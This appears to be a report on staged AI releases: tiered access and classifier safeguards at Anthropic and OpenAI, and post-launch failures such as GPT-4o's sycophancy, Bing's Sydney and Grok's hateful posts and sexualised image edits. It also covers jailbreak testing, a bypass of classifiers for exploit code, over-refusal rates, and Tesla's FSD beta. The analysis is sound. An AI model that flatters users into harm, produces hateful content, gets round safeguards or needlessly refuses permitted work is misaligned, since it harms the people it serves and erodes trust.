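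Trusted access loosens these restrictions for vetted users, while limits on flagged accounts tighten them. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests and monitors more of the user's activity than a single conversation. Such limits work best against someone with only one account, but companies trying to copy Anthropic's models often use thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

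### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic combined most of these methods in June 2026, when it released one model under two names. It released Fable 5 to everyone and gave the Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which lacked Fable's cyber safeguards.

Fable's classifiers screened for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

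Anthropic knew that many of the blocked requests would be harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably innocent requests that the classifiers block anyway. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and a user who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made Fable's margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

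Attackers are rare, so even an excellent classifier with a wide margin will mostly stop innocent people. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attempt at serious misuse, and the safeguards intervene in 5 percent of sessions. They then intervene 500 times for every real attempt, and even if they catch every attacker, 499 of those interventions affect someone else.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the safeguards before launch and paid for successful attacks. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An outside partner tried harmful cyber requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of the requests.

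The thousand hours without a universal jailbreak offer limited reassurance. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with one being found every 333 hours or so, and five people working full time would put in that many hours in less than two weeks. The rule also assumes that every hour of attack is equally likely to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. A short attempt by specialists may well be better evidence than a long one by people of varying skill.

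Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It does not expect to prevent them completely. To help with detection, it began storing all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, because an attack spread over many requests may look innocent in any one of them.

### What Anthropic has tightened and unlocked since

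Anthropic first tightened the safeguards after launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Their report led to the model's temporary withdrawal in June. Anthropic then tested other models and found that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often.

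If Anthropic's comparison is right, this change did very little to make the world safer, because an attacker blocked by Fable could have gotten the same help elsewhere. The better argument for the change is that the safeguards had failed to block something Anthropic meant them to block, and nobody could be sure at first how much else the same method would get past them.

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards on August 7. At launch, the company had blocked almost all biology questions because it was no longer confident that blocking a narrow list of weapons topics was enough. Its staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should catch. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*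 (2026) reports that biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in testing. Fable could now help people with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, but virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed blocked.

The 85 percent figure also indicates how broad the original block was. If the mix of questions stayed the same, at least 85 percent of the biology requests that Fable turned away at launch were ones Anthropic was willing to let it answer two months later.

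In September, Anthropic relaxed part of the cyber restriction with Fable 5.1. Anyone could now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session. Requests to test a system's defences by breaking into it, or to search compiled programs for flaws, still go to a weaker Opus model. In June, a method of making Fable find vulnerabilities had been serious enough to help take it off the market. Less than three months later, finding them in source code was a standard feature of a more capable model.

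The September rule is probably the better one, despite the apparent inconsistency. Anthropic's June tests had already shown that weaker models could find the same flaws, and defenders need to find a flaw before they can fix it. Fable 5.1 also kept some restrictions because it was more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company widened the cyber safety margin and reduced false alarms by making the classifiers better at telling requests apart.

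Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Fable 5.2 in November. It sends the model's flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and its flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Developers who use Fable through the API have to set up this rerouting themselves.

### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. By August the scheme had become part of Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen cyber requests. OpenAI recommends this tier for most defenders, who need to review code, study malware and respond to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, including GPT-5.5-Cyber and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

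OpenAI measured how often each option answered requests for advanced and potentially dangerous help, such as combining several exploits into one attack.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anyone, with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Switching off the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's training still led it to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a different model to answer them. Anthropic's system is simpler, since Mythos and Fable are the same model with different safeguards. The advantage of OpenAI's system is that someone who breaks into a Blue account still gets a model that refuses the worst requests.

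The percentages count answers regardless of their quality. On another of OpenAI's tests, which asked models to find vulnerabilities and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. A company could make a model refuse less often without making it more skilled, or the reverse.

To join either tier, users must prove their identity, accept restrictions on what they do and sign legal statements. Since September 1, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in. This is sensible because a criminal who cannot pass the checks may try to take over the account of someone who has. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry more risk from both misuse and the model's own misbehaviour.

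GPT-6 Astra went through a slower version of this process. It was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level, meaning it could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to extend access to the model's advanced cyber capabilities from the first testers to Daybreak Blue members.

### What evidence unlocks a capability, and who decides?

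Companies publish fairly clear criteria for locking a capability. Anthropic restricts biology because it judges that its models have reached CB-1, the threshold at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its September system card puts Fable 5.1 below the next threshold, CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of either kind. OpenAI's "Critical" level is similar.

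The criteria for unlocking are much vaguer. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less after security researchers complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber, and checked that the new model was still below "Critical". Anthropic cited customer feedback and more precise classifiers as the reasons for its August and September changes. Both times it gave the percentage reduction in false alarms but no matching figure for how many dangerous requests the new classifiers missed, so readers can't tell whether the changes also helped attackers.

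A rule for when to unlock a capability could start from a scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes four questions: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first question also applies to a capability that a company is considering unlocking. If freely available models can already do the same thing, withholding it protects almost nobody.

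Under that test, though, whenever a less careful company releases a stronger model, a careful one can say that its own restrictions no longer add much, even if defenders are no better prepared. A company could guard against this by also asking whether defenders have had the capability long enough to find and repair the most serious flaws. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a condition for ending a restriction.

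Anthropic decides what the public version will answer, but the US government has influenced who gets the less restricted one. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. In September, Mythos 5.1 was again available only to organisations in the United States, and Anthropic was consulting the government about admitting others. The government was also a partner in Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, through which biologists apply for access. By November, Anthropic had expanded this programme and the one for cybersecurity.

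European rules largely let developers decide whether and how to stage access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, lists staged access as a possible safety measure. Its examples are limiting API access to vetted users, widening access gradually based on monitoring after launch, and not publishing a model's weights at first. A company that signs the code must take appropriate measures against the most serious risks, but it can choose other measures from the list. The code also sets no minimum length for a stage and no test for ending one.

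### What blocked users lose

Most people lose little from the stricter safeguards. In Anthropic's own results on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, so the stricter safeguards lowered the score by roughly five points. On a test of scientific work in November, Anthropic reported a difference of less than one point between the two versions of 5.2.

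Averages like these, and the figure of 5 percent of sessions, don't show how unevenly the classifiers affect users. Someone who writes marketing copy may never trigger one, while a virologist triggers one in nearly every session. In August, even after the biology update, Anthropic conceded that professional researchers and drug developers could not yet use Fable for their work. The people best placed to develop new medicines with a stronger model were therefore the last to get it, though they could still use Opus 5.

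When a model refuses a cyber defender's request, a weakness can go unfixed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, any of which could give an intruder greater control of a machine. An attacker with a different tool might find some of the same flaws while defenders wait for approval.

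Trusted access reduces this loss mainly for people who can get through the checks. A bank has a security department to fill in the forms, but a small water company may not have anyone who knows that the programme exists. OpenAI has recognised this problem, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services. But money doesn't help an organisation excluded because of its country, even though a hospital outside the United States runs much of the same software as one inside it.

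Safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour can also stop work unrelated to security. OpenAI warned that its monitors might pause long tasks by mistake. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user can review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

Users who know about a restriction can rephrase the question, try another model or apply for access. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter article by an AI researcher, found the cyber and biology filters too sensitive but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them, partly because users saw a notice when the filters intervened. It objected more seriously to the limits on AI development work, which at first came without a notice. Users who aren't told that an answer has been degraded may rely on it, and they can't report the false alarms that the company needs to know about to fix the classifier.

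### Open weights cannot be locked again

Almost all of these methods depend on the model staying on the developer's servers. Classifiers, rerouting, account checks and monitoring are separate systems, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them. Refusal training comes with the weights, but a user with modest resources can remove most of it by further training. Because nobody can recall published weights, a dangerous capability discovered later stays available.

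Developers can still widen access to a model in stages before they publish the weights. They might offer it only through an API at first, as the EU code suggests, and watch how people use it. This would reveal common kinds of misuse while the developer could still withdraw the model. But API users are subject to its safeguards, so a few months with little misuse might only mean that the safeguards worked. The developer also needs to know what the model can do once somebody has removed them.

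Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers acted as attackers and trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and cyberattacks. They concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level of danger, and OpenAI published the weights. Training a model this way is a far better test for open weights than a trial with ordinary users. But the test is only as good as the researchers' methods, and people who download the model can keep trying better ones for years.

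A developer can also stage a release by giving the weights to approved researchers first. Meta did this with its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. A leak from a trusted access programme is less serious when the model stays on the company's servers, because the company can close the account.

The most durable option is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The resulting model resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far more than refusal training usually withstands, and was otherwise about as capable as before. It could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method suits biology better than cyberattacks, because a model can be useful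 without having read papers on dangerous viruses but would program poorly if it had never learned how software fails.

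## Why do AI failures surface within days of public release?

Companies hold back the capabilities they expect to be dangerous, but most well-known failures of AI products came from behaviour that nobody had thought to hold back. Users often found it within days. In five of the seven cases below, the company had already tried the product on a limited group.

| Product | Limited exposure first | Release to discovery | What was wrong | Who noticed | Time to repair |
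|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, Feb. 2023 | Tests in India from late 2020 | About a week | Insults and declarations of love | Preview users, journalists | Cap on chat length after 10 days |
| Gemini's images of people, Feb. 2024 | None reported | Up to three weeks | False historical images, needless refusals | Users | Switched off after three weeks, back about six months later |
| Google's AI Overviews, May 2024 | Year-long opt-in trial, tests on live searches | Days | Advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza | Users | More than a dozen fixes within 16 days |
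| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A/B test on a small number of users | Two to three days | Flattery, support for harmful ideas | Users, OpenAI's staff | Rollback complete after about five days |
| Grok, July 2025 | None reported | Hours | Antisemitic posts, praise for Hitler | Users, xAI's staff | Switched off after 16 hours |
| Claude, Aug. 2025 | Small canary groups | Weeks | Worse answers, stray foreign characters | Users | From 8 days to more than 6 weeks |
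| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Use by Anthropic's staff | Days to weeks | Forgetfulness, weaker programming | Users | 4, 15 and 34 days |

### How GPT-4o passed its A/B test

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and its main model was GPT-4o. OpenAI explained what went wrong with that month's update in two post-mortems, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

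OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably made the model more likely to agree with users. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

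The updated model was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty. It encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs, which it wrote.

The update had gone through four kinds of check. OpenAI's standard test questions gave generally good results. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, plus some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In the A/B test, the small group of people who tried the model seemed to like it. In the fourth check, which the staff called a "vibe check", experienced colleagues talked to the model and judged how it behaved. Some said it felt slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

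OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease, and it launched. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal a flaw in the training, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to judge whether it was better. Running the same test on ten times as many people would have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. The testers' impressions were vague, but they didn't depend on thumbs-ups.

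The testers' warning may look clearer in hindsight than it did at the time, since OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine. But postponing a change to the model's personality for a week would have done little harm, because the update wasn't urgent.

The rollout was also too fast to be useful. It began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. If the rollout had stopped at 5 percent of users over the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have had the update, enough to produce the same complaints. A longer first stage would probably have caught this fault, as long as somebody read the complaints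 as well as the scores.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This addresses the mistake because it lets the company stop a release on a hunch. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks, and said it would sometimes run an "alpha" phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

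Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI now gives testers' doubts more weight. In September 2026 the company decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a major model, but a routine change to a model's tone gets much less scrutiny.

### Questions that no tester had asked

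AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. They began as an opt-in experiment in May 2023, PPC Land reports. A year later, Google launched them across the United States and expected them to reach hundreds of millions of people there by the following week, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*.

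Before that launch, Google had invited attacks on the feature, tried it on samples of typical searches and tested it on a share of live traffic. These tests did not prepare it for the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Google's *AI Overviews* explains that practically nobody had asked Google this before, and hardly anyone had written seriously about it. One of the few pages that addressed it was satire republished by a geological software company, and the overview repeated it. The suggestion to put glue on pizza came from a discussion forum.

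Another year of the trial would probably not have helped much. A sample of typical searches contains few strange ones, and users had little reason to invent them until the first screenshots spread. People then typed in nonsense to see what would happen. Paying a few hundred people to provoke embarrassing answers would have been a better test before release than adding a million ordinary users.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and forum posts. It also reported that fewer than one in 7 million queries with an overview broke its content policies. That rate still allows up to about 140 violations per billion such queries, and it excludes answers that were wrong but didn't break a policy. Some of the most alarming screenshots in the public's reports, including ones about smoking in pregnancy, were fake.

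Google's trouble with Gemini three months earlier was much easier to foresee. The company had tuned its chatbot to show a range of people when someone asked for a picture of, for example, football players. Raghavan (2024) admits in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". As a result, Gemini produced racially diverse people in historical scenes where this was inaccurate. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that users began noticing faults soon after the launch, but the images went viral only about three weeks later. Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people that same week, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

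A few testers asking for scenes from a history textbook could have found this fault in an afternoon, so the size of the first group hardly mattered. Raghavan also writes that, over time, the model became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. A short trial might have missed that second fault.

Duration mattered for one of the faults in Claude Code. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the tool keep clearing it at every turn, so Claude continued working but increasingly without the reasoning behind what it was doing.

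The bug got past human and automated reviewers, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. A half-hour canary release could easily have missed it too, because the bug appeared only after a session had been idle for longer than that. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

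A soak period, in which engineers release a change to a small group and wait a while before releasing it more widely, is well suited to catching a bug like this. Anthropic now plans to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers get.

### Faults that disappeared into the average

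Anthropic already used canary groups in August 2025, when three bugs made Claude worse. The first bug initially sent about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says its tests didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging across all requests would also have made the decline hard to detect. Suppose Claude normally completed 80 percent of tasks, but only 70 percent when requests went to the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests were affected, the overall completion rate would fall by 0.08 percentage points, and engineers would need about four million scored tasks in each group they compared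 to have a good chance of detecting the drop. If 16 percent of requests were affected, they would need about 10,000 in each group.

The damage was much more obvious to the users who suffered it. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. A few people therefore got bad responses for hours while most saw nothing wrong, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules, which limit when engineers can read conversations, slowed the work further.

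A bigger canary group would have helped only modestly, but counting the users who got unusually many bad responses in a day might have helped a lot. A longer trial would have done little unless it was still running on August 29, because the change that made the bug serious came more than three weeks after the bug itself. Anthropic has since built more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

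Anthropic had a similar problem again in April 2026, when it told Claude Code to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, and one showed a 3 percent drop. The company withdrew the instruction four days after release.

### The complaint from India

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group on February 7, 2023. Within days, users posted conversations in which it insulted them. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him.

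Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but someone outside the lab had apparently already discovered them. On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those other people saw the following February. Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature under that name in India since late 2020, using earlier models.

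This first stage lasted about two years, so a longer one was unlikely to have helped. Bloomberg (2023) reports that the company spent months tuning its models to fix hostile replies of this kind. Outsiders can't tell whether the people who decided on the February launch knew how bad the replies could be. According to a data specialist whom Mollman quotes, the Microsoft representative who answered the forum post seemed to have no idea what the complaint was about.

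The February preview worked better as a stage. Thurrott's *Microsoft Acknowledges Feedback on its New Bing AI Chatbot* notes that "millions" of people were still on the waitlist after the first week, so the fault came to light before they had access. Microsoft's report on that week, *The new Bing & Edge*, traced the odd behaviour to conversations of 15 or more questions. The company then limited users to five turns per conversation and fifty a day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. It sensibly staged the return of longer conversations, raising the limit per conversation to six turns the next week and saying it intended to go further.

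In the week that users found Sydney, 71 percent of ratings for Bing's answers were thumbs-up. Anyone judging the launch by that number alone would have called it a success, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o two years later.

### A public that looks for faults

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people in public on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an update accidentally restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the conversation engaging. By the next day, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

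In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI says that the update was live for 16 hours. The company found the harmful lines by removing instructions and watching what changed. The fast discovery is unsurprising, since everyone on X could see the replies and many people enjoyed provoking more of them. But some of the worst replies were unprovoked, so a rollout stage of any size or length would probably have been enough to expose the problem. A canary on a few percent of traffic would probably have produced examples overnight.

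People who don't use a feature sometimes find its faults. In July 2026, Meta let people make AI images of any adult with a public Instagram account by tagging that account. Meta didn't notify the person pictured, and anyone who didn't want to be included had to opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Privacy advocates and a Hollywood union objected. Meta launched the feature on a Tuesday and dropped it that Friday, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

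The software worked as Meta had designed it to. A preview with a million users might have gone very well, because the people making the pictures were having fun. Meta would have learned more by describing the feature to a hundred people who might appear in the pictures.

### Does fast discovery show that public release works?

These cases can also support an argument against long previews. Microsoft (2023) called learning from the public preview of Bing "critical to our success", and Google wrote of AI Overviews that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". With GPT-4o, users found a fault in a weekend that OpenAI's review had missed, and the company reversed the update in days. If each such fault is minor and somebody will always find it quickly, a long preview mainly delays a useful product.

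The number of people needed to find a fault is usually far smaller than the number exposed to it. Bing's preview users found Sydney while millions of others were still waiting for access, and OpenAI could have discovered GPT-4o's problems from a small fraction of its users. Some faults will still appear only after launch, whatever the company does, and no company can anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will type.

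The argument also assumes that finding a fault ends the harm. At the start of 2026, users of X discovered that Grok would edit photos of real people to undress them. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly three every second, and that about 23,000 of them showed children.

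Fixing the problem with Grok's image tools took longer than discovering it. On January 9, xAI limited the tools on X to paying users but left them free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X announced further restrictions on January 14, according to Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). TechSpot notes that reporters in Britain could still get Grok to make sexualized edits after that. Rolling back a feature also doesn't delete pictures that people have already saved and shared.

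Famous failures also give a misleading idea of how quickly faults come to light. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) mentions Meta's image tool and a Google Earth feature that lasted one day. A list of features that companies withdrew within days leaves out any fault that took longer to find. A chatbot that praises Hitler also makes a better headline than a slight decline in the quality of answers.

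The table has the same bias. Bing, Gemini, AI Overviews and Grok are in it because they made news, and their faults each attracted attention within a few hours to about three weeks. The two Claude cases are there because Anthropic published detailed post-mortems, and several of those faults lasted for weeks. Without the post-mortems, outsiders would have had little more than scattered complaints that Claude seemed worse. Nobody knows how many faults of this kind companies never trace.

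### Harms that take months

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to detect in any single conversation, because a chatbot's replies to a lonely user may each be kind and harmless when read alone. The harm comes from talking to the chatbot evening after evening, or from no longer calling friends.

OpenAI wrote in its second post-mortem that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. It already had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of its pre-launch checks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update was prompted by a later *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". By then OpenAI had long since finished rolling back the update.

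In March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used the chatbot most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation but not to different amounts of use, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use caused the loneliness. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

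At that rate, a preview with 5,000 people could eventually include seven or eight of them. Duration is a bigger obstacle than rarity, because a two-week preview ends before most attachments have had time to form. The usual measures may also be misleading. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-ups and how much people use the product, and someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may well score high on both.

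To detect this, a company would have to follow the same people for months and compare them with a control group. LinkedIn does something similar after some releases, but the company would also have to ask about people's lives as well as their satisfaction.

Rolling back a model also harms users who have come to depend on it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been available for 15 months, with GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

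## What did Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta show about testing on the public?

In October 2020 Tesla began letting selected people try software that steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets, and it widened the group over the next two years. It called the software Full Self-Driving (FSD) beta, although the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Unlike most chatbot faults, a fault in this software could kill someone who had never used it.

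### From a few testers to millions of cars

Most of the first testers worked for Tesla. In March 2021 the company told California's vehicle regulator that the programme had 824 cars, 753 of them with employees. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the same month that about 2,000 owners had the beta.

In September 2021 Tesla let any US owner who had bought the FSD package ask to join the beta, and it chose among them by a Safety Score. About 1,000 drivers with perfect scores got the beta in October. Tesla then lowered the required score in steps to 80 out of 100 by September 2022, when about 160,000 owners were eligible. That November it removed the score requirement and opened the beta to every buyer of the package in North America. By February 2023, 362,758 cars had the beta, 31 times the number that had installed one faulty version in October 2021.

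In spring 2024 Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving Beta "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and gave most US owners of compatible cars a free month of it. The new name made the driver's job clearer but no longer indicated that the software was being tested.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a handful of cars, carrying invited passengers and an employee in the front passenger seat. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reports that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without these employees by August 2026. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla's unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by September 3. That day, Tesla also put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service.

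Tesla's robotaxi service reached its eighth city in November. The Chinese site IT之家 (2026) lists seven cities where the cars carry no monitor. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this included supervised driving.

### Choosing drivers by score

To calculate the Safety Score, Tesla predicted how many collisions a driver would have per million miles. It used five habits: setting off collision warnings, braking hard, turning sharply, following too closely, and ignoring the car's warnings until its driver-assistance system switched itself off. If *c* is the predicted number of collisions, the original formula was approximately

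score = 115.4 − 22.5 × *c*.

Before these drivers had tried the beta, Tesla expected those who scored a perfect 100 to have 0.68 collisions per million miles and those who scored 80 to have 1.57, or 2.3 times as many.

Starting with careful drivers probably protected people, but it made the early results a poor guide to later ones. Even if the beta had no effect on safety, its crash rate should have risen as Tesla admitted lower-scoring drivers. Careful drivers are probably also better at catching the software's mistakes, so the same fault could be harmless in the first group and cause crashes in a later one.

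Tesla could reduce this problem by studying the moments when drivers took over, as well as crashes. Cars sent back video and other recordings, and early testers had a button for reporting mistakes. Engineers used this material to retrain the software. Tesla also removed drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It published the score drivers needed to join, but no error rate the software had to meet before Tesla admitted more drivers.

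### The weekend of version 10.3

Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 to its beta testers. Tesla described what followed almost hour by hour in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States.

On Sunday morning, drivers began reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the fault occurred when a car woke from a parked mode in which one of its two computer chips was asleep. The chips failed to communicate properly, and the networks that interpret video ran less consistently. Their estimates of other vehicles' speeds were sometimes wrong, which made the car brake when there was no danger.

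Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. By Sunday evening, engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to recall the 11,704 cars affected, and all but 17 had the fix by the time it filed the report on Friday. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

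Staging worked well here, because a fault that might have reached hundreds of thousands of cars a year or so later reached fewer than 12,000. But the group was much larger than necessary. Cars wake from a parked mode every day, so a few hundred of them would probably have exposed the fault by Sunday morning. Musk defended the public beta by saying that Tesla's own testers could not cover every combination of hardware and conditions. That is a good reason to have some outside testers, but not to give all of them a new version on the same night.

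Unlike most website rollbacks, this one also took away a safety feature. For about a day, some drivers had no automatic emergency braking, which protects them even when they drive the car themselves.

Tesla filed a recall even though it had already repaired almost every car. InsideEVs explains that NHTSA requires a recall when a company uses an over-the-air update to correct a serious safety defect. Without that rule, Tesla would not have had to publish the chronology.

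### Recalls and investigations

The vehicle counts below are cars that had the software or were eligible for a fix. They are not counts of cars that misbehaved.

| Opened | Action | Vehicles | Problem | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2021 | Recall | 11,704 | False warnings and sudden braking | Update installed |
| Feb. 2022 | Recall | 53,822 | Rolling through stop signs | Tesla disabled the feature |
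| Feb. 2023 | Recall | 362,758 | Unsafe driving at intersections, speeding | Update released |
| Dec. 2023 | Recall | About 2 million | Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive | Update released; NHTSA began reviewing it in April 2024 |
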